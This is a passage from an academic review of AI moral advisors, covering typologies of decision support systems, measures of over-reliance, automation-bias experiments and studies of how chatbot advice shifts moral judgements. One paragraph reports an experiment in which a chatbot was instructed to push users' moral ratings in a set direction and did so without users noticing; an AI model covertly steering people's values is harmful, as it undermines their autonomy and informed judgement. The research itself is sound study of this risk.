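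They illustrate this last objection with a man called Geoff, who believes it is fine to eat mussels. On a beach he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. Just before they go into the boiling water, the animals say "cook me". Geoff might be touched and change his mind, while a computer would apply its rule for mussels. A current language model, however, would very probably treat a talking mussel as a reason to stop, so the objection now depends on the claim that recognising such a reason without feeling anything is not moral judgement.

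Their objections to auxiliary systems apply however capable computers are. Once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the result, which they can do without understanding how it follows from those values. If the system stopped working, their decisions might be little better than before. The system also doesn't encourage them to question the values they entered. Savulescu and Maslen had conceded that their program might encourage deference instead of "deeper reflection".

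The threefold division has a gap because it combines two questions, who makes the decision and whose values guide it. Klincewicz's engine is not auxiliary, because it applies principles its developer chose, and it is not exhaustive, because its users are free to ignore it. A triage program with a built-in rule for ranking patients also fits neither category, and hospitals are much more likely to buy such a program than a brain implant.

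Liu and colleagues, whose 2022 article Poszler and Lange discuss, divide systems by their aim. "Narrow" moral enhancement helps users make ethical decisions, and "broad" moral enhancement improves their character. A doctor who follows good recommendations for five years may make good decisions without learning anything. Researchers could therefore assess narrow enhancement while people are using a system, but to assess broad enhancement, they would have to take the system away and see how people decide without it. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) favours the broad aim and argues that to make users morally better, a system must expose them to correct and convincing moral reasoning.

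### The review and its types

Poszler and Lange tried to combine the proposals and criticisms in one framework. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore for work published up to the end of 2023 and found 1,731 results, or 1,211 after removing duplicates. They excluded 1,099 after reading titles and abstracts, and could not obtain three more. They read the remaining 109 in full and dropped 75, mostly because a text was about building ethics into machines, did not discuss effects on decisions, or did not concern decision support systems. That left 34 texts, and they found 11 more through citations, for a total of 45.

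One classification mainly distinguishes process-oriented systems from outcome-oriented ones. A process-oriented system guides users through their own reasoning without aiming at a fixed answer. An outcome-oriented system steers them towards an answer that follows from principles chosen beforehand. An outcome-oriented system is participatory if the user chose the principles and heteronomous if the developer did. This classification fills the gap in the threefold division, because a heteronomous system can advise without taking over the decision.

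Poszler and Lange also sort the systems' features into three kinds. Informational features give facts without suggesting how to act, analytical features examine the user's decision, and suggestive features recommend something. This scheme resembles Silver's distinction between informative and suggestive guidance, but adds analysis. The table applies it to the intensive-care case.

| Feature | Process-oriented tool | Participatory tool | Heteronomous tool |
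|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Lists the options, with arguments for and against each | Reminds the doctor of the values she entered | Reminds the doctor of the hospital's triage rule |
| Analytical | Asks for her reasons and points out contradictions | Warns her if her choice conflicts with her values | Warns her if her choice breaks the rule |
| Suggestive | Advises on carrying out the choice she has made | Recommends the patient who fits her values | Recommends the patient who fits the rule |

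Suppose the doctor has the process-oriented tool and types that she would admit the woman, who has young children. The tool prompts her to consider whether she would choose a childless woman of the same age. It also alerts her that she has been awake for twenty hours. It never recommends which patient to admit, but once she has decided, it helps her arrange care outside the unit for the other patient.

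With the participatory tool, she has divided 100 points between two aims, giving 40 to admitting the patient more likely to leave hospital alive and 60 to admitting the patient whose chances the bed improves more. With the bed, the man has a 70% chance of leaving hospital alive, 30 percentage points higher than without it, so he scores 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46. The woman has a 55% chance with the bed, 45 points higher than without it, so she scores 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 45 = 49, and the tool recommends admitting her.

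The heteronomous tool applies "sickest first", which Poszler and Lange give as an example of a principle developers might embed. Without the bed, the woman has a 10% chance of leaving hospital alive and the man has 40%, so this tool also recommends the woman. The doctor would see the same words on the screen as with the participatory tool and might not know whose principles produced them. A tool's type can also depend on who counts as the user. If the hospital's ethics committee divides the 100 points and the doctor only reads the result, the tool is participatory for the committee and heteronomous for the doctor.

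### From type to effect

Poszler and Lange derived four effects on individuals and three on society from the 45 publications, and formulated nine propositions about what causes them. One proposition is that a system's influence comes from both its creators and its own properties, such as complexity, and that the two shape each other. Another is that this influence works through the process-oriented and outcome-oriented methods. Each of the other seven propositions concerns one of the effects.

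| Effect | Meaning | Prediction for outcome-oriented systems, compared with process-oriented ones |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation enhancement (individual) | Users reason better about ethical decisions | Less |
| Motivation enhancement (individual) | Users are more willing to carry out their decision | Depends less on type than on properties that appeal to emotion, such as immersiveness |
| Autonomy enhancement (individual) | Users are better able to decide by their own principles | Less |
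| Action enhancement (individual) | Users carry out an ethical decision | Possible with both types, though the result may not count as "ethical" |
| Moral deskilling (society) | People lose moral skill through lack of practice | More |
| Restricted moral progress (society) | People discover and apply fewer new values | More |
| Responsibility gap (society) | Nobody is morally responsible for an outcome | More |

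On this evidence, Poszler and Lange suggest that companies should build process-oriented systems where possible and avoid heteronomous ones. The evidence is thin, since only five of the 45 publications were empirical, all of them from 2020 or later, and the rest were conceptual. The propositions are therefore hypotheses, which Poszler and Lange present for others to test. If many philosophers expect recommendations to weaken moral skill, their agreement shows that the worry is widespread, but not that people who used such systems became less skilled.

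Poszler and Lange leave open how the type of system affects users' motivation. One reason they cite is a finding by Krügel and colleagues, among the few measured results in the review, that people who received moral advice from ChatGPT tended to present its position as their own. This complicates the idea that process-oriented systems might be expected to motivate users more because people who reason their way to a decision feel that it is theirs.

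Some of the propositions are also hard to test because they are close to true by definition. Poszler and Lange describe process-oriented systems partly as ones that keep users active in the reasoning, which already implies much of the prediction that these systems lead to more deliberation. To test this prediction, a researcher would have to classify systems by something else, such as whether they make a recommendation, and measure deliberation separately.

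The proposition about action has a different problem. Poszler and Lange define action enhancement as carrying out an ethical decision, but they doubt that blindly following a recommendation counts, because someone who does so acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. This changes the question from whether the doctor gave the bed to the right patient to why the doctor did so. Both questions matter, but a study that combined them could record a failure even if the system had led every doctor to admit the right patient.

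### Can a process-oriented system be neutral?

The case for process-oriented systems depends heavily on their neutrality, and Poszler and Lange describe the systems' features as neutral. But their review reports that scholars disagree on this point, with some seeing decision support systems as dispassionate and others thinking they reflect their creators' biases.

The survival tool shows how difficult neutrality is. Poszler and Lange list predictions among the informational features of process-oriented systems, so a tool that shows two percentages and recommends neither patient belongs to that type. But the choice of measure favours one patient or the other, so the developer may be deciding who gets the bed even though the tool has no suggestive features.

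It would be fairer for a developer to show every measure and leave the doctor to choose, but no number of measures is neutral. The original comparison had four, three of which favoured the woman, and a tired doctor might just count them. Adding a measure for survival at three months, or removing one of the four, could change the count.

Giubilini and Savulescu compare their advisor with Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-ethical fact, so nobody has to decide which facts are morally relevant. Real software can handle only some of the facts and needs a criterion for selecting them. Giubilini and Savulescu take that criterion from the user's own values. A process-oriented system cannot do this because it begins without a fixed set of user values. Unless it asks the user what she considers relevant, its developer has to decide. In this respect, a participatory system may impose less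 on its users than a process-oriented one.

Questions can also steer people. Some of the questions Lara and Deckers suggest for their assistant are open, such as "Why?", but others put pressure on the user, such as "Do you know that this is not a common value?" The assistant might ask that of a doctor who wants to draw lots for the bed but not of a colleague who wants to save the most lives, though being uncommon does not make a value wrong.

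When Lara and Deckers argue that machines cannot be moral agents, they point out that "it is good to be consistent" is not a truth of logic, so valuing consistency is a substantive judgement. But the assistant they design presses users to be consistent, and even to name an overall criterion that unifies all their moral judgements. Many people believe that fairness and welfare both matter and that no single criterion ranks them. By Lara and Deckers's own argument, an assistant that treats this belief as a fault is applying a value.

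*Meta-ethics and AI* reports the broader claim that any system giving moral advice implicitly takes a position on whether moral facts exist independently of human attitudes. This claim seems too strong for a system that only points out contradictions, since users can care about contradictions whatever they think morality is. The claim is more convincing for a system that claims to detect moral facts. Klincewicz and Frank warn that without a reliable way of knowing moral truths, such a system may mistake bias for moral fact.

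There is some evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements without their noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. Among the 26 people who could be included in the comparison of low ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 included for high ratings, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than another that discussed non-moral matters, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they did not notice its influence.

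Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out the possibility that ratings changed only because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time. The chatbot always pushed ratings in that same direction. The study is therefore evidence that conversation can influence moral judgement powerfully and inconspicuously. However, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the study does not show that a system designed to be even-handed would have the same effect.

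Lara and Deckers hope the assistant will strongly influence its users. They expect people to find its reasoning harder to resist than advice from other people, partly because users will feel proud of a decision that is "completely theirs". That pride is harmless if the assistant's questions are even-handed, but if the questions are slanted, users will defend a conclusion that the developer helped choose and be less likely to look for the slant.

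The two types still differ. If the doctor answers a leading question by explaining why she disagrees, she has to think about her reasons, whereas she can reject a recommendation without doing so. Process-oriented systems can also be fair in a weaker sense than "neutral" implies if they give each option on the screen the same scrutiny, let users add options, and state how the developer selected the facts.

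### The user's values, or a snapshot of them

Participatory systems take their values from the user, but this may not avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues object that the system works from a "transient and noisy snapshot" of those values. Poszler and Lange agree and conclude that even participatory systems limit their users' autonomy. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the related criticism that advisors are supposed to embody stable principles even though experience, culture and social norms keep changing what people value.

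The recommendation can depend on how the doctor happens to divide her 100 points at one moment. If she gives 45 points to the chance of leaving hospital alive and 55 to what the bed adds, the man scores 48 and the woman 49.5. If she reverses the weights, the man scores 52 and the woman 50.5. A shift of ten points changes who gets the bed, and few people could say whether their considered view was 45 or 55. A screen that shows only "admit the woman" would hide how close the scores were.

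Values recorded earlier may still be a better guide than newly recorded ones. A doctor who set her points on a quiet afternoon, after discussing them with colleagues, might be glad of them at three in the morning, when she feels drawn to a patient of her own age. The system then helps her keep to a decision she made under better conditions, which is odd to call a loss of autonomy. What matters is how carefully she formed the values and whether she can easily revise them, and a participatory system could do well or badly on both.

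Giubilini and Savulescu believe that their advisor would prompt users to revise their moral views. Suppose a user enters utilitarian principles and the advisor tells him to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third, or he might conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and change his principles. Rawls described such adjustments and called the state they lead to reflective equilibrium. This is a good reply to the charge that recommendations stop people from thinking, but it only works when the advice is surprising. If a user's biased values feel natural to him, the advice will too, and nothing will prompt him to reconsider.

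*Beyond Ethical Alignment* objects to this by asking what happens when a user's principles are inadmissible. Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters" to prevent the advisor from ever recommending, for example, killing or stealing. They admit that the filters would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, and they think a group of moral experts could help set the limits. But a filter is a principle that the user did not choose, so a participatory system with filters is partly heteronomous.

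They also suggest ready-made versions. A user who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know which principles apply could choose an advisor programmed by Catholic experts, leaving every other choice to them. It is hard to call this system participatory in the same sense as one in which the user sets every priority, although some people would see choosing it as an exercise of autonomy, since believers have always turned to authorities they trust. The two subtypes are better understood as the ends of a scale, where a system's place depends on how many of the principles the user chose and how well the user understood them.

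### A chatbot that asks and then recommends

Systems that combine questions with recommendations predate today's chatbots. An ethics app from the Markkula Center at Santa Clara University asks users how an action would affect other people in terms of utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue. Users then rank these criteria, and the app calculates a score and advises them whether to change their plan. Lara and Deckers list it as a forerunner of their Socratic assistant, but its final step looks participatory by Poszler and Lange's definitions. Developers have since begun to build moral advisors on language models. For example, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* presents a design that uses several such models.

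Classifying each exchange separately is a reasonable start, but it overlooks how the exchanges depend on each other. If a chatbot asks the doctor for her reasons, that exchange is process-oriented, and if it then recommends a patient based on her answers, the next one is participatory. Suppose the chatbot asks, "Would you want your own father turned away because of his age?" The doctor says no, and the chatbot recommends drawing lots because she has said that age should not count. Classifying the exchanges separately captures that the question left the decision to her and that the recommendation followed her values. It misses that the chatbot drew out the principle with a loaded question and then applied it as though she had brought it to the conversation.

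A chatbot may also recommend something without applying any fixed principle. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue. Later models may be more consistent, but the finding reveals a gap in the framework, which defines outcome-oriented systems as those that steer users towards answers that follow from principles chosen in advance. A chatbot that favours the woman in one conversation and the man in the next also steers its users, but they cannot identify a principle to disagree with.

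To classify a mixed conversation, a researcher would need to know whether the user held the principle behind the recommendation before the conversation began, which is hard to establish afterwards. Lara and Deckers's rule that the user answers first would help, because the transcript would then open with what the doctor thought before the chatbot asked her anything.

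## What counts as over-reliance on advice

If a transcript opens with the doctor's own answer, a researcher can see whether she changed her mind after reading a chatbot's advice. It is harder to establish whether she should have. Most research on this question uses tasks with a correct answer, such as reading a gauge, so that researchers can count mistakes. In such tasks, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found little agreement on how to measure either.

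### Counting mistakes

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor the records of 100 past patients and asks her to judge whether each one left hospital alive. She writes down an answer, sees the survival tool's prediction, and then gives a final answer. The hospital knows what happened to every patient. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Her first answer | Tool's prediction | Patients | Final answers that match the tool |
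|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

The most useful measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow after being right at first. This doctor did so in 9 of 12 cases (75%). The matching measure of under-reliance is the share of correct advice that people reject after being wrong at first, which she did in 4 of 22 cases (18%). Schemmer and colleagues, whose approach Raees and Papangelis describe, count the successes instead. Their "relative self-reliance" is the share of wrong advice she rejected after being right (25%), and their "relative AI reliance" is the share of correct advice she adopted after being wrong (82%).

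*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both of these measures alongside the switch fraction, which is how often people switch to the system's answer after disagreeing with it. The doctor disagreed with the tool about 34 patients and switched to its answer for 27 of them, or 79%. Those 27 switches include 18 corrections and 9 new mistakes, so the switch fraction measures how much she relied on the tool but not whether she was right to.

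A looser measure counts every case where the final answer matches wrong advice. It would give 17 out of 20, or 85%, although in 8 of those cases she had made the mistake before she saw the prediction. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies used this looser measure and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, so two papers can report quite different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

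Researchers can tell whether advice changed a person's answer or merely matched it only if they record an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. In practice, though, a hospital system may display its estimate as soon as the doctor opens the patient's record. The experiments mostly study people who have already committed to an answer, and these people may be harder to sway than people who see the advice first.

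### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The doctor's final answers were right for 79 patients, up from 70 before she saw the tool's predictions. She did better overall even though she followed three-quarters of the wrong advice she could have resisted.

She might have done slightly better by following all of the tool's advice. When she and the tool disagreed, the tool was right about 22 patients and she was right about 12. If she couldn't tell when the tool was right, her best policy was to switch every time. She would then have been right about 80 patients and scored 100% on the main measure of over-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that judging whether reliance is appropriate requires comparing the accuracy of the person and the system.

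It is fairer to call her behaviour over-reliance if she could have told the cases apart, for example because some records contained a test result that the tool ignored. Someone who used that information perfectly would have been right about 92 patients. Schemmer and colleagues similarly define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To show over-reliance, an experimenter therefore has to count the mistakes and show that participants had the means to catch them.

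The same problem arises when people give numbers instead of choosing between options. For these judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the doctor first puts the man's chance of survival at 50%, sees the tool's 70% and settles on 65%, the weight is (65 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is unstable when her first estimate is close to the tool's. If she starts at 69% and moves to 70%, the weight is 1, though the tool has hardly influenced her.

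Whether 0.75 is too much depends on the tool. If her errors and the tool's are independent, and neither's estimates tend to be too high or too low, the weight on the tool's advice that minimises the expected squared error is her average squared error divided by the sum of hers and the tool's. If she is typically off by 15 points and the tool by 10, the best weight is 225 / (225 + 100), or about 0.69, so she relied on the tool slightly too much. If the tool is typically off by only 5 points, the best weight is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9, so she relied on it too little.

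### Automation bias in the cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiments on automation bias, using simulated flight. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a system's directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

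In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response for another six.

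Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the other instruments contradicted every one, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the events, because five extra correct button presses would not make up for shutting down a working engine.

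Skitka then tried to find out why people follow wrong directives. She gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would turn off. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students went with the more reliable source. A scenario about a car's warning system also produced no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make these errors in the simulator mainly because they fail to look at the other instruments, not because they look and then discount what they see.

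That is encouraging, since it suggests that people reason sensibly about conflicting evidence once they have noticed it. But the written scenario printed the reliabilities side by side, which made them much easier to compare. A doctor using the survival tool sees its percentage but no figure for the reliability of their own judgement.

Later research has moved from cockpits to AI but has not found an easy way to get people to catch wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raees and Papangelis report that explanations have often increased over-reliance. They also cite a review of automation bias by Romeo and colleagues, which suggests that users' expertise and knowledge of AI play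 a role too. Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and in seven the researchers only simulated the AI.

### Why people stop checking

Saved effort is probably the best supported explanation. Checking a directive takes attention, and most of the time it confirms what the system recommended. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth the effort, such as when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Raising the stakes made no difference in Skitka's written scenario about the plane, but both readings were already on the page, so skipping one saved no effort.

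People may also over-rely on a system because they see it as an authority. Skitka found that students who thought the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds. Yet the students as a group underrated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so people can over-rely on a system without having an especially high opinion of it.

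There is less direct evidence about time pressure. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (*Capable but Amoral?*, 2022) suggest that people rely more on mental shortcuts when they are short of time, but everyone in their experiment had 30 seconds for each decision, so it could not test whether having less time made a difference. Skitka's students had to track a moving target throughout, so her results might partly reflect how busy they were.

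Shared responsibility is the cause with the most obvious moral importance. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. But Skitka asked them about this afterwards, when those who had missed events had a motive to say that watching for them was the aid's job. In a further experiment, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. This suggests that a second doctor may not catch what the first one misses, although Skitka had also given the co-pilots a page of multiplication problems, which may have distracted them.

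Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Doctors may likewise misremember whether they checked a recommendation, so researchers who ask them may get wrong answers.

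### When there is no agreed answer

Skitka could identify commission errors, in which students followed wrong advice, because the students also had gauges that were never wrong. There is no equally reliable way to check who should get the last intensive-care bed, so a researcher cannot count how often doctors followed wrong advice about it.

Researchers can still measure how much the advice influences people. The advice effect is the share of people who choose an option when a system advises it, minus the share who choose it when the system advises against it. Suppose 200 doctors read about the two patients, and a researcher randomly assigns 100 to see "admit the woman" and 100 to see "admit the man". If 72 doctors in the first group and 48 in the second choose the woman, the advice effect is 24 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, the researcher can estimate that at least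 24% of such doctors would choose whichever patient the system recommended.

A third group given no advice would show how much each kind of advice changed the doctors' choices. For example, if 65 out of 100 doctors chose the woman without advice, then advice in her favour raised that share by 7 percentage points and advice against her lowered it by 17.

A large advice effect does not prove over-reliance, because good arguments should persuade people. Doctors advised to admit the woman might read that the bed improves her chances more, while those advised to admit the man might read that he is more likely to survive with it. A doctor who had overlooked either point should take it seriously, but each doctor reads only one of them. The two groups could therefore make very different choices even if every doctor reasoned well from the information they had.

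Nor does a small effect prove that people deliberated well. Doctors who ignored every argument would produce an advice effect of zero.

To show over-reliance, a researcher has to find influence that the reasons given for the advice cannot explain. One way is to test the recommendation without its argument. If "admit the woman" alone sways doctors as much as the same recommendation with its argument, the argument probably did not persuade them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it can be sensible to defer without hearing reasons. A junior doctor might reasonably follow an experienced ethicist who has no time to explain. But she would want some reason to think the ethicist is good at such questions, and a track record is hard to establish when nobody knows the correct answers.

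Random advice is a stricter test of over-reliance. If doctors know that a coin toss selected the recommendation, it carries no information about who should get the bed, so any influence it has on them needs another explanation. The one respectable explanation is that a doctor thinks the two patients have equal claims and is glad to let chance decide. Researchers can test for this by first asking how strongly she favours either patient. If she clearly prefers to admit the man but then follows a random recommendation to admit the woman, this explanation doesn't justify her choice.

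A researcher can also discredit the source, perhaps by showing participants that it gave the opposite advice an hour earlier. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that inconsistent AI advice can still influence moral judgements. The inconsistency is evidence of over-reliance only if the people who follow the advice know about it.

The most direct test of whether people distinguish good advice from bad would vary the quality of the argument. Some doctors would read a sound argument for admitting the woman, and others one with a plain factual error or an irrelevant premise. If both arguments shifted doctors' answers equally, the doctors were not examining what they read. The test should include people who already favour the woman, because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. Their answers would not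 change, so they would add nothing to the advice effect, even though they would be relying on a bad argument for a view they now hold more firmly.

### What people say about machines and morality

Over-reliance on moral advice from machines would not be much of a problem if people distrusted it enough to ignore it, and many do express distrust. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human to an algorithm without a good reason, and algorithm appreciation when they give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe evidence of both. People have followed algorithms more readily than humans when forecasting a song's popularity. But they lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human expert after seeing a mistake, and they tend to resist algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective.

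Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Later researchers have often explained this by people's belief that moral judgement requires a mind capable of understanding and compassion. But the finding concerns machines that make decisions, and people might still accept advice from a machine they would never let decide.

Myers and Everett examined how people respond to advice in four studies with 2,604 participants, published in 2025. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. They also had less trust in human and AI advisors who gave utilitarian advice, such as harming a few people for the greater good, and they expected AI to give more utilitarian advice than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision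 expected to disagree with it more than with a human in future.

This aversion depends on the role people imagine for the machine. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked people about companies that used either an AI or a human to enforce existing ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labour. In a study of 259 people, intentions to buy the company's shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with a human executive. In a similar study about a bank, participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives, which seems to explain much of its appeal.

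Their last study was less favourable to AI. In it, 302 people directly compared an AI with a human, rating which would produce more ethical results on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be, so on average people did not prefer the AI in either role. In the earlier studies, each participant had judged only the AI or only the human, and a company that appoints an AI to police its suppliers may look better on its own than next to an honest human alternative.

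None of the five studies measured whether anyone followed an AI's moral advice. Tolmeijer and colleagues measured something close to this in a simulation where 428 people played drone operators. In one version, toxic gas was spreading from a factory and participants could deliver gas masks to only one place. They might have to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The expected numbers saved are about 28, 44 and 44, so someone who wants the best chance of success should choose differently from someone who wants to save the most people on average. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. The human or AI advised some participants and decided for others, who could veto the decision.

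Participants rated the AI expert as more capable and the human expert as more morally trustworthy. Averaged over the four decisions, they followed the AI about 54% of the time and the human 53%, although they should have followed the human more if moral trust governed reliance. At first they accepted the human's choice slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance. In the last two decisions they accepted the AI's choice more often, by 7 and then 5 percentage points. Neither expert gave clearly bad advice, so the AI made none of the obvious mistakes that usually make people reluctant to rely on it. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference, although the result was not far from the usual threshold for significance.

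This experiment cannot show over-reliance because it included no bad advice. It also had no group without advice, so the 54% includes people who would have chosen the same place anyway. It does show that people can rate a machine as less moral than a person and still accept its moral recommendations just as often. Wolff's four-study dissertation similarly found no meaningful difference in how much AI and human advisers changed people's moral decisions.

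Attitudes predict behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. What people said therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did (0.425 squared). Surveys of trust also tend to compare a machine with a human adviser, but a doctor alone on a night shift may have only a chatbot to ask.

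## How advice changes moral judgements in experiments

The best-known experiments on moral advice from machines come from one team, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl. The experiments measure the advice effect, which is the gap in answers between people given opposite recommendations. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) studied advice from a chatbot. A year earlier, the team had published experiments on simpler algorithms, testing whether people would ignore a machine they had good reason to distrust.

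### An adviser modelled on criminals

In the 2022 experiments, people in the United States imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some were recruiters with two candidates for a job, and the stranger was better suited to it. Others were prosecutors deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or health officials filling the next place on a waiting list for donated kidneys. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. They then marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they leaned towards the stranger. The instructions said that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice.

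The researchers recruited 2,017 people and analysed the 1,593 who passed a comprehension check. In the table, anyone who scored below 50 counts as favouring the friend.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend after "acceptable" | Favoured the friend after "unacceptable" | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 20 points |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial people | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
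| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11 points |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 point |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 points |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but they followed advice from the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as advice from an impartial person. This is some of the best evidence of over-reliance on moral advice, because the participants knew that the algorithm was a poor source.

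The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers tested the algorithm modelled on criminals before the human criminal, so they did not randomly assign participants to the two advisers. The advisers also differed in ways other than one being a machine and the other a person. An algorithm built from many people's judgements might seem less erratic than one convict, and participants may have assumed that someone had checked it before it was used. A fairer comparison would have set the algorithm against a panel of convicts.

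### ChatGPT and the footbridge

The chatbot study used the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

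In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Krügel and colleagues asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They kept three answers arguing for the sacrifice and three arguing against it. They showed each participant one of these answers and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

In the footbridge case, 63% of participants approved of the push after ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice and 25% after it argued against, a difference of 38 points. When the same answers came from a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%, a difference of 55 points. The 17-point gap between these two effects only just misses statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that people treat the two advisers alike, although Krügel and colleagues call the effects almost the same. The advice also changed judgements in the switch case.

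In the study, 80% of people said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This is often cited as evidence that people underestimate how much the chatbot influences them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If 44% of people would approve of the push without advice, ChatGPT's answers raised approval by 19 points in one group and lowered it by 19 in the other, so about 81% of people in each group could truthfully say that the advice had made no difference.

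The judgements people said they would have made without the advice are better evidence. If the people who admitted to being influenced had been the ones the advice moved, these hypothetical judgements would have been the same whichever advice they had received. But they differed according to the advice, and in three of the four comparisons they differed as much as the actual judgements did. People may therefore admit to influence at roughly the right rate and still be wrong about whether the advice influenced them.

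The larger problem is that Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense to study people who read the advice, but the rule can inflate the effect. A participant who skims past the advice, gives his own opinion, and later guesses that the advice agreed with him will pass the check only if it did. A sample made up entirely of such people would show an advice effect of 100 percentage points, even though the advice had influenced none of them. Nobody knows how many of the 767 were guessing.

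A Japanese study without this exclusion got a mixed result. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, gave 1,814 people advice written by GPT-4, a later model, and attributed it to ChatGPT or to an expert. In an earlier survey of 111 people who received no advice, a baseline the American study lacked, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% of the push. Advice moved judgements about the switch in both directions but made no significant difference to judgements about the footbridge, where the American study had found a large effect.

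Ikeda suggests that the group without advice revealed this difference. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people advised for the push can be compared with people advised against it without such a group. The sample was also large enough, with more than 100 people per condition, to make an effect of 38 points obvious. Logical advice may do little against strong revulsion, as Ikeda also suggests, or the Japanese participants may have resisted persuasion on this point more than the Americans did. The exclusions in the American study could also account for some of the gap. Until someone tests the same advice with the same checks in both countries, the size of the footbridge effect should not be generalized to other people and chatbots.

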